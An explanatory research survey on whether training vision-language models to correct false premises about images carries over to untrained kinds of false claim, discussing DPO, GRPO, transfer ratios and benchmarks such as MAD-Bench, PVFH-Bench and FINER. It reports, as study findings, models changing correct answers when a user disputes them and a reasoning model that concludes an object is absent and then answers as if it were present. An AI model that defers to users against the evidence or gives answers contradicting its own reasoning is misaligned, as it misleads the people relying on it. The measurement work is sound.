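# Whether training vision-language models to correct false premises transfers to unseen kinds of false claim

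## What a false premise about an image is and how transfer is measured

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Some questions that people ask these models contain a false premise, which is a statement about the image that the question asserts or assumes and that the image contradicts. Models often answer as if the premise were true. The desired reply is a premise correction, which states that the premise is false.

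Training can make models correct false premises more often, but most of the training data concerns objects that are absent from the picture. It is much less clear whether a model that has learned to correct claims about a missing dog will also correct a wrong number, a wrong colour or a misquoted sign. Researchers call it transfer when a model improves on a kind of false claim, or a form of question, that was not in the training data.

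### One photograph, five false questions

Suppose a photograph shows two women at a café table under a green parasol. A bicycle leans against the wall to the left of the door, and a sign on the door reads OPEN. There is no dog. Each question below contradicts one of these facts, and its claim type is the kind of fact it contradicts.

| Claim type | Question with a false premise | Premise correction |
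|---|---|---|
| Existence | What breed is the dog under the table? | There is no dog. |
| Count | What are the three women drinking? | There are two women. |
| Attribute | Who is sitting under the red parasol? | The parasol is green. |
| Relation | Does the bicycle to the right of the door have a basket? | The bicycle is to the left of the door. |
| Image text | Why does the sign say CLOSED? | The sign reads OPEN. |

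A model can easily answer each of these questions without correcting the mistake. "Coffee" may even be a correct answer to the count question, but it leaves the wrong number uncorrected.

A related failure can occur even when the question contains no false premise. For example, a user asks how many women are at the table, the model correctly answers two, and the user replies that there are three. The model fails if it then changes its answer, since the image is the same. The flip rate is the share of answers that a model changes after a user disputes them.

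### Why the data began with objects

*Question Relevance in VQA* (Ray, Christie and colleagues, 2016) trained early systems to detect questions that do not apply to an image, and reached 74% accuracy on false premises. Its dataset paired questions with random images, so many questions had nothing to do with their images. *The Promise of Premise* (Mahendru, Prabhu and colleagues, 2017) built a harder dataset called QRPE (Question Relevance Prediction and Explanation). Each entry contains a question, an image that fits it, a similar-looking image in which exactly one premise is false, and the premise itself. For a question about the colour of a fork, the fitting image shows a meal with an orange fork and the other shows a meal with chopsticks.

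QRPE has 53,911 entries, of which 50,035 concern the presence of an object and only 3,876 concern an attribute. False premises about objects are easier to produce because a program can find an image without a fork by looking for a missing label in COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. False attributes are harder to find because "old" and "red" can both be true of the same dog, so Mahendru and colleagues used only opposites and rival values, such as green for red. They tried relations but gave up because verbs don't exclude each other in the same way. They also filtered out counting questions, reasoning that "How many giraffes are in the image?" does not presuppose any giraffes.

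Their best model reached 76.7% on object premises and 56.0% on attribute premises, where guessing gives 50%. They suggest the gap arose because attributes vary more in appearance and each had fewer examples. Those systems are long obsolete, but datasets still have many examples of objects and few of anything else.

### Seeing, answering and objecting

A model that describes the breed of a nonexistent dog may have failed in different ways. It may not have detected that there is no dog. It may have detected this but be unable to report it when a user asks directly. Or it may answer the direct question correctly and fail only when a question assumes there is a dog.

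Two question forms separate the last two cases. An existence question, such as "Is there a dog?", asks whether an object is in the image. A presupposition question, such as "What breed is the dog?", takes an object or property for granted. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) tests several models with both forms about the same absent objects, chosen because they usually accompany what the image does show, such as a baseball cap in a baseball scene. With objects drawn from COCO's labels, Qwen2-VL-7B correctly denied the object in 86.8% of existence questions but rejected the presupposition in only 59.3% of cases. Molmo-7B-D fell from 61.2% to 29.1%. The presupposition questions also ask for a detail, such as the logo on the cap, so the two forms differ in task as well as in grammar. But poor visual recognition alone cannot explain the gap, because both forms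 use the same objects and images.

The effect occurs with scientific figures as well as everyday photographs. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) found that questions presupposing nonexistent elements in scientific figures misled all eight tested models more than any other deceptive technique. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, scored 0.76 for resisting explicit false values and 0.63 for resisting these implicit assumptions.

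*Grounding the Ungroundable* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) measured all three abilities in a single model, Qwen3-VL-8B. When the model answered 150 questions about absent objects, it rejected the premise in 68. When it was told not to answer, and only to name anything that the question assumed and the image lacked, it caught the false premise in 138, with a yes-or-no question as confirmation. On a separate set of photographs, from the sixteenth layer onward, one direction in the model's internal activations separated questions about absent objects from matching questions about present ones in 97–99% of pairs. That direction began to predict the model's denials only around layer 20, and then imperfectly. So the model has information about absence that often does not show up in its answers.

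Such evidence is easiest to get for objects, but something similar is possible for counts. *See, Think, Use* (2026) asks a model to draw a box around each instance of what it has to count. If the model draws the right number of boxes and can also work out the answer from a correct text description, the paper classifies a wrong answer about the image as "seen but not used".

Leaving an error uncorrected can be reasonable even when a model has detected it. People often do this. If someone calls a train a bus and asks when it leaves, a helpful bystander may just give the time. For that reason, *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does not treat every missing correction as a failure of perception or as deference to the user. A low correction rate alone therefore does not establish the cause.

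### Three ways to train a correction

The experiments on transfer use three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model questions with correct answers and makes those answers more probable. The answer to the dog question would be "There is no dog under the table." SFT trains the model only on the kinds of question in its data, and ordinary data contains few questions with false premises. *Unveiling the Ignorance of MLLMs* (2024) traced part of the models' bias towards affirmative answers to this shortage.

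Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected: "There is no dog" against "It looks like a beagle." As *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed, a simple loss over such pairs can replace a full reinforcement-learning procedure. For one pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

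Here $\Delta$ is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model in training and "ref" for a frozen copy of the starting model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference between the two gaps counts. At the start the gaps are equal and the loss is about 0.69. In *FINER*, a study of detailed false questions, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) set $\beta$ to 0.1. Widening the trained model's gap by 10 then lowers the loss to about 0.31. If every preferred answer in the data starts with "No", the model can lower its loss by saying "No" more often. Xiao and colleagues therefore train on true questions as well as false ones.

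Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to one prompt, a reward function scores each, and training favours the answers that beat their group. The score that matters for answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. Suppose one answer in four corrects the premise and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The correction then gets a score of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four accept the false premise, all four score zero and the group supplies no signal, which is awkward for a claim type that the model never corrects. A round of SFT beforehand can put some corrections among the samples. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, use this order, SFT and then GRPO, although their stated purpose for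 the SFT stage is to teach the answer structure and basic skills.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) found that reinforcement learning carried over to changed rules and visuals in a card game and a navigation task, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) struggled. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared the two methods across visual and text benchmarks and found no clear winner. Neither study was about false premises, so the choice of training method is at most a weak reason to expect transfer.

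### The transfer matrix and the transfer ratio

A transfer matrix has a row for each type of claim used in training and a column for each type used in testing. The numbers below are invented. They are the percentages of correct responses from one model before training and after each of three separate training runs of equal size.

| Trained on | Tested on existence | Tested on count | Tested on attribute |
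|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Existence | 80 | 26 | 42 |
| Count | 50 | 50 | 34 |
| Attribute | 64 | 29 | 70 |

Training on existence raises the count score by 6 points, from 20 to 26. Whether that is a lot depends on what was attainable. Training on counts directly raises it by 30, so existence training delivers a fifth of the possible gain. This is the transfer ratio: the gain on a claim type from training on another type, divided by the gain from training on that type itself. In symbols, with $S_{ij}$ for the score on type $j$ after training on type $i$, and $S_{0j}$ for the baseline,

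$$T_{i \to j} = \frac{S_{ij} - S_{0j}}{S_{jj} - S_{0j}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that training on the other type worked as well as direct training, 0 means that nothing carried over, and a negative value means that the training did harm. The ratio can differ between directions. In the invented table, attribute training produces 0.6 of the possible gain on existence (24 points out of 40), while existence training produces 0.3 of the possible gain on attributes (12 out of 40). This difference would make some sense, since a model has to find the parasol before it can check the colour.

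*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) uses a similar measure, the Transferability Index, which divides the gain on other tasks by the gain on the mathematics that the model trained on. The transfer ratio instead divides by the gain from training directly on the target task, because that shows how much improvement was possible. When direct training adds only a point or two, the denominator is mostly noise and the ratio can take almost any value. Full matrices of this sort are rare, though Xiao and colleagues measured one.

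### What exactly is new in the test

"Generalizes to unseen data" can mean several things, only one of which is generalizing to a new claim type. A model trained on absent objects and tested on wrong counts is being tested on a new claim type. If it is trained on "Is there a dog?" and tested on "What breed is the dog?", the question form changes but the claim type does not.

A model's score can also depend on which answers the prompt allows. *DRScaffold* (2026) reports that an untrained model answered 9.0% of a set of false-premise questions correctly. Adding a hint that the answer could be an option letter, a short text or "None" raised accuracy to 76.3% without any training. Only 21.2% of the replies combined the right answer with correct reasoning, so the hint seems to have led the model to answer "None" more than it improved its understanding of the error. Training that happened to teach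 the same answer would have looked like a large gain in premise correction.

The images can also come from a new source. Ishraq and colleagues ran their premise check with the same prompts on a development set built from COCO photographs and on VistaQA, a benchmark in which 27% of the questions rest on a false premise. The check detected 92% of the false premises in the development set and 71% in VistaQA. Within VistaQA, it detected 84% in driving scenes and 60% in robotics scenes, where the typical image is only 320 by 180 pixels.

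The image can also be blank or unrelated to the question, which seems to be a different problem. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trained models to decline in these cases. Training on examples with such images produced this behavior, but generic refusal training did not.

A new benchmark usually changes several things at once, such as the claim type, the form of the claim, the images and the scoring, so a gain on it does not identify what transferred. To test transfer to a new claim type, an experiment has to vary the claim type while keeping the form and the images fixed.

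### Why every false question needs a true twin

A test might contain 100 pairs of questions about images like the café scene, each with a false question ("What are the three women drinking?") and its true version ("What are the two women drinking?"). A model that objects to everything gets all 100 false questions right and all 100 true questions wrong. It would score 100% on a test of only the false questions, and its 50% accuracy over all 200 still looks like partial competence.

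Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers both versions correctly, and here it is 0%. A model that never objects also scores 0%. A model that gets 80% of each version right scores between 60% and 80%, or 64% if its errors on the two versions are independent. Xiao and colleagues use this measure with five answer options per question, so guessing gets 4% of pairs right.

Over-rejection means rejecting a true premise or declining an answerable question. The always-objecting model is an extreme case, but milder ones are common. Without its confirmation step, the premise check of Ishraq and colleagues caught 148 of the 150 false premises in the development set, but it also flagged 105 of 410 valid questions. With confirmation, it caught 138 false premises and flagged 17 valid questions. Reporting only the false premises caught would have favoured the version without confirmation,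 which was worse. On VistaQA, even the check with confirmation overrode 110 of 843 answers to valid questions, and 63 of the overridden answers had been right.

### Two hypotheses

Suppose training on absent objects works, and the model now corrects the question about the dog. It may have learned a general habit of checking a question's assumptions against the image and pointing out any mismatch. Or it may have learned a response to one kind of question, which is roughly to deny the object when a question of this form names one that seems out of place.

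If the habit of checking is general, transfer ratios should be well above zero for every claim type that the model can perceive, and close to 1 in the best case. The gains should persist when existence questions are replaced with presupposition questions. Accuracy on true twins should hold steady, because checking a true premise will confirm it. The model should also resist somewhat more when a user disputes a correct count, although it may give way to users for other reasons.

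The narrow hypothesis predicts high scores on the diagonal of the matrix and low scores elsewhere. It also predicts that training will cause false objections to questions that have true premises but resemble the training examples.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) documents that damage in Tülu 3, an open, text-only language model whose training data is public. About 250 of its training questions had the form "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with an answer that denied the invention. The trained model wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues retrained models with some of the false questions removed, or with true ones added in the same format, the models made fewer wrong denials. All the models rejected more than 90% of the false inventions, so a test with only false questions would hardly have distinguished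 the good data mixtures from the bad ones.

This shows that narrow learning can happen, and how easily, but not that training on images has the same result. Image training may well transfer to some claim types and not to others. A low transfer ratio can also arise because the model cannot perceive the fact in question. If it cannot count the women in an image when a user simply asks how many there are, it has no basis for correcting a user who says "three", even if it has learned to correct false premises. Each claim type therefore needs a direct question about the same fact alongside the question with the false premise.

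## MAD-Bench and PVFH-Bench: what a single benchmark score can hide

Researchers often cite a higher score on a benchmark that wasn't used in training as evidence of transfer. Whether the gain is evidence of transfer depends on which false claims the benchmark contains, and in what proportions. MAD-Bench (Multimodal Deception Benchmark), from 2024, is now mainly of historical interest, but it illustrates the problem. Its 1,000 image-prompt pairs cover five kinds of false premise: 778 concern objects that are not in the image, 115 misdescribe the scene, 51 concern text recognition, 32 concern a count and 24 concern an attribute.

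### Questions written from captions

In *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write the questions. In the first version, GPT-4 read the human-written captions of a COCO photograph and had to ask about an object the captions didn't mention. From captions about baked goods and a pan of lettuce, it wrote "What type of fruit is present on the table?" The instructions ruled out questions starting with "Is" or "Are" because the best models already handled those fairly well. The researchers then filtered the questions by hand, which was necessary because an object missing from the captions could still be in the photograph.

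In the current version, GPT-4o writes the questions and grades the answers, with a separate rule for each category. Its grades matched human judgment in 98% of the cases checked. But the rules mostly test whether a model objects, and much less whether its correction is right. For counts, the rule states that the question names too many objects and that a correct answer describes fewer, but the grading prompt does not include the true number. If a question mentions three women and the photograph shows two, an answer describing only one would satisfy the rule.

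This rule also means that every false count is too high. The third woman is then much like an absent object, so a model trained on absent objects might reject a count that is too high more easily than one that is too low. MAD-Bench cannot test this because it has no false counts that are too low.

The text category is similarly ambiguous. One published example asks what recipes are in "the cookbook", when the cover shows that the book is about technology. The false claim is about the kind of book, and the words on the cover are the evidence against it. This tests something different from asking why a sign says CLOSED when it reads OPEN, where the false claim is about the text itself.

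### What 778 questions do to a total

The overall MAD-Bench score is the share of all questions that a model gets right, so large categories dominate it. The table shows how much the overall score rises when a model improves from 50% to 90% in one category and stays the same in the others. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for a category score of 50%.

| Category | Questions | Gain in total score (points) | Margin at 50% (points) |
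|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent object | 778 | 31.1 | ±3.5 |
| Scene | 115 | 4.6 | ±9.1 |
| Text recognition | 51 | 2.0 | ±13.7 |
| Count | 32 | 1.3 | ±17.3 |
| Attribute | 24 | 1.0 | ±20.0 |

A model that improved by 40 points only at rejecting absent objects would gain about 31 points overall, while one that improved by 40 points in only the other four categories would gain about 9.

These figures depend on the mix of questions. In the first version of MAD-Bench, only 244 of the 850 pairs concerned absent objects, so the same improvement on objects would have added 11.5 points to the total score. That version also had 132 questions with false spatial relations, the category in which GPT-4V did worst. Leaving them out would have raised GPT-4V's total from 75.0% to 79.6%. The current version has no such category, although the abstract of *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?* still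 lists spatial relationships as one.

In the first version of MAD-Bench, scores varied widely between categories, and the order of the categories differed between models. CogVLM got 52.7% on absent objects and 15.0% on counts, while Kosmos-2 got 0.4% on absent objects and 21.5% on attributes. Qian and colleagues suspect that models trained to mark objects with boxes, as Kosmos-2 was, try to locate whatever the question names. GPT-4V was far ahead of the other models, but its scores still ranged from 50.4% on spatial relations to 96.4% on a small set of visually deceptive images, such as mirror reflections. In the current version, GPT-4V has the highest total, but GPT-4o would overtake it if each category counted equally.

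A model's total score can rise while its accuracy in one category falls. Qian and colleagues added a paragraph to the prompt encouraging models to think carefully before answering. All five models tested this way improved overall. GPT-4V went from 82.82% to 92.23%, and MiniCPM-Llama3-v2.5 gained 63.56 points. Yet accuracy on counts fell for four of the five, which the totals alone don't show. Each count question is worth about three points within its category, so a small fall may be chance.

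### How little 24 questions can show

Reporting each category separately solves the weighting problem but exposes another. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual formula for the 95% margin around a score $p$ on $n$ questions:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 12 of 24 attribute questions right, the margin is 20 points either way. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which applies to large samples, and is unreliable for small ones. If a model gets all 24 right, for example, the margin is zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 31% to 69% for 12 correct answers and from 86% to 100% for 24. They also advise treating each sub-task separately, so having 1,000 questions in the whole benchmark doesn't make the attribute score more precise.

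Transfer depends on a change in score, which is even harder to measure. Suppose training on absent objects fixes five of the 24 attribute questions and breaks two others. The score rises by 12.5 points, but the margin of error on that change is about 21 points. If training directly on attributes gains 40 points, the transfer ratio is 12.5/40, or 0.31. Even if the 40 points were exact, the data would fit any ratio from about −0.2 to 0.85, a range that includes harm, no transfer and nearly complete transfer.

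### A newspaper and a magazine

*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) avoids the problem of unequal categories. It has four questions about each of 258 COCO photographs, 1,032 in all. The initials stand for "premise-induced visual fixation hallucination", the paper's term for accepting a false premise about an absent object because something in the image resembles it.

For each photograph, the model Qwen3.5-Plus picked one clearly visible object and one absent object that a person could mistake it for at a glance, such as a newspaper and a magazine, or a tennis ball and a baseball. The absent object could not appear anywhere in the photograph, and the visible object could not belong to the absent object's category, which rules out pairs like "wine bottle" and "bottle". A human check of 114 absent objects found one error.

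Another prompt produced an ordinary object that was absent from the photograph and didn't have to resemble anything in it. This prompt produced only 36 different objects for the 258 photographs. The table shows the four questions, with a newspaper as the visible object, and the average accuracy over fifteen runs. Ten models were run without explicit reasoning, and five of them were run again with it.

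| What the question tests | Example | Correct response | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible object, direct | Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97.36% |
| Confusable absent object, direct | Is the magazine in the image? | No | 77.78% |
| Ordinary absent object, presupposed | Is the television mainly in the upper half or the lower half? | There is no television | 72.76% |
| Confusable absent object, presupposed | Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half? | There is no magazine | 43.51% |

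The models recognized visible objects almost without fail. They had moderate trouble with direct questions about a confusable object and with questions that presupposed an ordinary absent object, and much more trouble when a question presupposed a confusable one. If resemblance and presupposition lowered scores independently, multiplying each model's scores on the two middle rows would roughly predict its score on the last row. For the ten models without explicit reasoning, the predicted average is 56%, but the actual average is 45%. Qwen3.5-Plus and Seed-2.0-Lite match their predictions almost exactly, while the other eight fall short. For most models, a presupposition lowers accuracy more when the image contains something that could be mistaken for the missing object.

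Scores also varied widely between models around the 43.51% average. Without explicit reasoning, Qwen3.5-Plus reached 74.81% on the combined questions and Gemma-3-4B only 1.94%, although Gemma correctly said the same objects were absent in 62.79% of direct questions. Qwen3.5-Plus may have had an advantage because it had picked the absent objects, but it still got about a fifth of the direct questions about them wrong.

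The choice of judge also affects some models' scores. Seed-2.0-Lite often said the object was absent but then gave a position anyway, either for a lookalike or for an imagined version of the missing object. It scored 68.60% on the combined questions under the original judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, and 54.26% under a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini. The average over all ten models fell much less, from 45.2% to 42.4%.

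### Reasoning towards the wrong answer

Wang and colleagues compared five models with and without explicit reasoning and found that the models caught fewer false premises when they reasoned before answering. Average accuracy on the combined questions fell from 60.93% to 40.16%. On direct questions about the same confusable objects, it rose slightly, from 79.3% to 81.2%. Reasoning therefore hurt the models when a question took the missing object for granted, but did not make them worse at recognizing that the object was missing when asked directly.

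More than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors on the combined questions involved objects that the same model had correctly said were absent when asked directly. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus was asked whether a license plate was to the left or right of a street sign. It concluded in its reasoning that there was no license plate, considered which nearby sign the user might mean, and then answered "right". More often, the models treated a real object in the image as evidence for the absent one. For example, one response called a newspaper on someone's lap "the magazine (or newspaper)" and then gave the magazine's position.

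The two Qwen3-VL models have separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions, which may differ in more than whether they reason, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of reasoning. But the drop also appears in the three other models, and it is largest in Qwen3.5-Plus, at 38 points. The two Seed models allow several levels of reasoning effort, and neither improved consistently as effort increased.

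Researchers studying transfer therefore have to keep the reasoning mode the same before and after training. If they turn reasoning on only for the test after training, the change could easily hide a real gain.

### Spatial questions without a false spatial claim

All the presupposition questions in PVFH-Bench come from eight spatial templates. Five compare the absent object with the visible one, asking whether it is to the left or right, above or below, closer or farther away, larger or smaller, or more to the left or more to the right. The other three ask where the absent object is in the picture: towards the left or right side, in the upper or lower half, or nearer the foreground or background.

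None of these questions contains a claim about where anything is. "Is the magazine to the left or to the right of the newspaper?" leaves the position open, and its false premise is that the image contains a magazine. A false spatial premise requires two objects that are both in the image and a wrong statement about their relative position, as in the earlier question about "the bicycle to the right of the door" when the bicycle is on the left.

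If a model trained only on absent objects improves on these questions, that doesn't show that the training carries over to spatial relations, even though the templates are spatial. The model could get every question right by saying that an object, such as the magazine, isn't there, and still accept the bicycle on the wrong side of the door. A false premise should be classified by which part of the question the image contradicts, even if the question asks about something else.

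### Which comparisons can show transfer

PVFH-Bench can show transfer between question forms, from direct questions about absent objects to questions that presuppose those objects are present. But it has no matching presupposition questions about visible objects, such as "Is the newspaper mainly in the upper half or the lower half?", though these would be easy to add. A model that denied every object would therefore fail only the questions about visible objects and score 75% overall, more than the average of 72.86% over the fifteen runs. MAD-Bench has the same weakness to a greater degree because all its prompts are deceptive.

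POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a widely used test of whether models report absent objects, balances true and false claims. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced it with 500 COCO images and six questions per image, all of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Half ask about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen at random, because they are common across the dataset, or because they often appear with objects in the image. Early models such as LLaVA answered "yes" to more than 95% of the questions, so anything that made them say "no" more often could raise their scores.

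A higher POPE score after training on similar direct questions shows, at most, that the model can handle new images and objects. If the model was trained on presupposition questions instead, the gain could show transfer from one question form to the other. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) also treats the two forms as placing different demands on a model. Either way, POPE doesn't measure how the model handles claims about counts, attributes or relations.

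Errors in POPE's labels also penalize models that have learned to object. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked the images for *RePOPE* and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. One image labelled "umbrella" showed a kite carried over someone's shoulder, so a model that correctly denies the umbrella loses a point. With corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first to tenth among 17 models on the main measure. Many models already exceed 90% on both present and absent objects, which leaves little room to measure further gains.

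*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built from 1,004 images, comes closer to a test across claim types. It has 4,924 direct questions about existence, 7,628 about attributes and 1,664 about relations. All are yes-or-no, so a researcher can train a model on existence questions and test it on attribute questions without changing the question format.

The category names can mislead here too. "Attribute" covers states such as colour, but also numbers and actions, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 68.5% on states, 75.4% on numbers and 84.1% on actions. "Relation" covers only whether two objects touch. The answer to every existence question is "no", so a model that always says "no" gets a perfect score on that part. The attribute questions include true claims, which such a model would get wrong. A higher attribute score, with steady accuracy on the true claims, would be reasonable evidence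 of transfer between claim types, though only for direct questions.

The weakest evidence comes from training on one benchmark and testing on a very different one. *HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) contains 7,748 questions about unusual real and synthetic images. Of the 608 test questions, 304 have false premises, 183 are visually difficult and 121 cannot be answered from the image. HaloQuest does not divide its false premises by claim type, whereas the later Judge Before Answer dataset has thirteen types.

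Training on a mixture that included HaloQuest raised the accuracy of one model, MiniGPT-4, from 63% to 69% on the hardest part of POPE. This is a real gain on new material, but the training also covered difficult and unanswerable questions, and the test used different images, question forms and scoring. The model may have learned to check premises, to interpret images better, or just to answer "no" more often. Even without these other differences, the gain would not show transfer to a new type of claim, because HaloQuest's false premises include absent objects and POPE tests for absent objects too.

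MAD-Bench's separate category scores come closest to what a transfer matrix for presuppositions requires. Researchers could train a model on the questions about absent objects and test it on those about counts and attributes, which have roughly the same form. But with only 32 count questions and 24 attribute questions, the test could detect only large effects. Without true versions of these questions, even a large effect might mean that the model had learned to object whether or not the premise was false. None of the five benchmarks combines presupposition questions on several separate claim types, enough questions of each type, and a true version of every false question.

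## FINER: training on one kind of false claim and testing on the others

FINER, released in March 2026, fills most of these gaps. It has thousands of questions about objects, attributes and relations, and every false question has a true version. Xiao and colleagues also trained copies of one model, each on a single kind of question, and tested every copy on all kinds, which produced a transfer matrix.

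FINER is short for "fine-grained negative queries". Most of its questions hide one false detail in an otherwise true description. In a preliminary test, InternVL3.5-14B answered yes-or-no questions whose correct answer was always "no". It got about 80% right when the question named a single object, but only about 20% when the question was a long description with several attributes and relations. A false detail is evidently much harder to catch among true ones.

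### From a scene graph to a false question

FINER's questions come from scene graphs, which list the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. For a photograph of a puppy at a door, a scene graph might record that the puppy is white, the door is dark green and the puppy "is looking out of" the door.

The benchmark has two versions. FINER-CompreCap uses 560 COCO photographs with human-annotated scene graphs. FINER-DOCCI uses 5,000 images with scene graphs that a language model extracted from long captions. Xiao and colleagues recommend FINER-CompreCap as the main test because its labels are less noisy, and the transfer matrix uses that version.

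For every element of the graph, a language model writes four false alternatives. The door might become light gray, or the puppy might face away from it. The language model doesn't see the image, so some of its alternatives happen to be true. To find these, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B tries to pick the original element out of the five. If it confidently picks an alternative instead, the language model writes a new one. For one image, the language model proposed "ground" as a false alternative to "wall", but the ground was clearly visible, so it replaced "ground" with "ceiling". FINER-CompreCap needed 907 such replacements.

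A program then turns the graph into pairs of multiple-choice questions. For example, it pairs the true question "Can you see cat and door frame in this image?" with the false question "Can you see cat and pillar in this image?" Each question has five options, one starting with "Yes, I can see" and four starting with "No, but I can see". The correct answer to the false question is "No, but I can see cat and door frame in this image." In FINER-CompreCap, object questions name up to six objects, and attribute and relation questions include up to three attributes or relations.

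The fourth kind of question starts with "what", as in "What is looking out of the door with a light gray color?" Four of the five options name a possible answer, such as the puppy or a hamster, and so accept the wrong colour. The fifth corrects it. When the question gives the right colour, the correct option is "the puppy" instead of the correction.

These "what" questions cover the same claim type as the attribute questions, but they presuppose the false attribute, whereas the attribute questions ask directly whether the model can see something. The matrix therefore tests transfer between claim types (among the object, attribute and relation questions, which share a form) and between question forms (among the attribute and "what" questions).

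For the three direct kinds, though, the true and false versions of a multiple-choice question offer the same five descriptions, and exactly one fits the image. A model could therefore get both versions right by ignoring the question and picking that description, without having learned to object to false premises. Xiao and colleagues included the correct description on purpose, since comparing descriptions makes ambiguous cases easier to settle. But a user who asks about a gray door doesn't supply the correct colour as an option.

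### Preference pairs from captions

The training data comes from Pixmo, a collection of images with long captions. Xiao and colleagues excluded COCO images and DOCCI's training images so that the models wouldn't train on material close to the tests. A language model, Phi-4-14B, reads a caption, extracts a phrase and changes one element of it. From a caption about a green Aston Martin with a chrome bumper, for example, it produces a false phrase about a yellow bumper. Templates then turn the two phrases into a true and a false question, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. In shortened form:

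| Question | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can you see the car with a chrome bumper? | Yes, I can see the car with a chrome bumper. | No, but I can see the car with a yellow bumper. |
| Can you see the car with a yellow bumper? | No, but I can see the car with a chrome bumper. | Yes, I can see the car with a yellow bumper. |

For "what" questions, Phi-4-14B writes both the questions and the answers, and the preferred answer to each version of a question is the rejected answer to the other version. One true question asks what is on a table near a box with a white top. The preferred answer is a pocket knife. The rejected answer is that the box has a white top, not a black one, which is true but corrects a mistake the user didn't make. The model learns from these pairs when to correct the user.

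Training uses the DPO loss from the first section, which falls as the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer widens. Written out in full, the gap is

$$\Delta_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid x, q) - \log \pi_\theta(a^- \mid x, q)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ is the question, $a^+$ is the preferred answer and $a^-$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(a \mid x, q)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole answer $a$, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same gap for the frozen starting model.

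Pairs that the model already separates well have less influence on training. *Direct Preference Optimization* shows that each pair's weight in the update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}))$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this value starts at 0.5, falls to 0.27 once the gap has widened by 10, and is below 0.01 once it has widened by 50.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive words, so training can lower the loss at either of the two places where the answers differ, the opening "Yes" or "No" and the detail "chrome" or "yellow". The true questions keep the model from learning to always open with "No". But "chrome" is in the preferred answer both times, so the model also learns to describe the bumper correctly, whatever the user asked.

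Xiao and colleagues found that long training on these pairs pushed the loss on held-out pairs close to zero but brought little or no improvement on the tests, and sometimes made results worse. The model probably learned to separate the pairs partly by cues that are useful only within this dataset. The researchers therefore limited the InternVL models to 160,000 examples.

### The measured matrix

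The subset experiment uses InternVL3.5-8B. Every training run has 160,000 examples, so the run on all four kinds presumably has about 40,000 of each. The table gives paired accuracy on FINER-CompreCap in percent, with the change from the untrained model in brackets.

| Trained on | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 74.2 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 25.5 |
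| Objects | 78.8 (+4.6) | 76.4 (+4.5) | 54.2 (+4.4) | 28.7 (+3.2) |
| Attributes | 71.3 (−2.9) | 76.7 (+4.8) | 56.8 (+7.0) | 26.5 (+1.0) |
| Relations | 69.2 (−5.0) | 73.0 (+1.1) | 66.7 (+16.9) | 24.1 (−1.4) |
| "What" | 75.9 (+1.7) | 75.3 (+3.4) | 55.0 (+5.2) | 46.5 (+21.0) |
| All four | 76.5 (+2.3) | 78.3 (+6.4) | 64.1 (+14.3) | 36.1 (+10.6) |

The transfer ratio is each change divided by the gain from training directly on the tested kind of claim, so direct training has a ratio of 1.

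| Trained on | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Attributes | −0.63 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Relations | −1.09 | 0.23 | 1 | −0.07 |
| "What" | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 1 |

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The test has 3,150 pairs of object questions, 1,669 of attribute questions, 2,140 of relation questions and 1,583 of "what" questions. If the two scores in each comparison were independent, the 95% margin on a change would be about 2 points for objects and 3 for the rest. The true margin could be smaller, because all the models answer the same questions, or larger, because many questions share an image.

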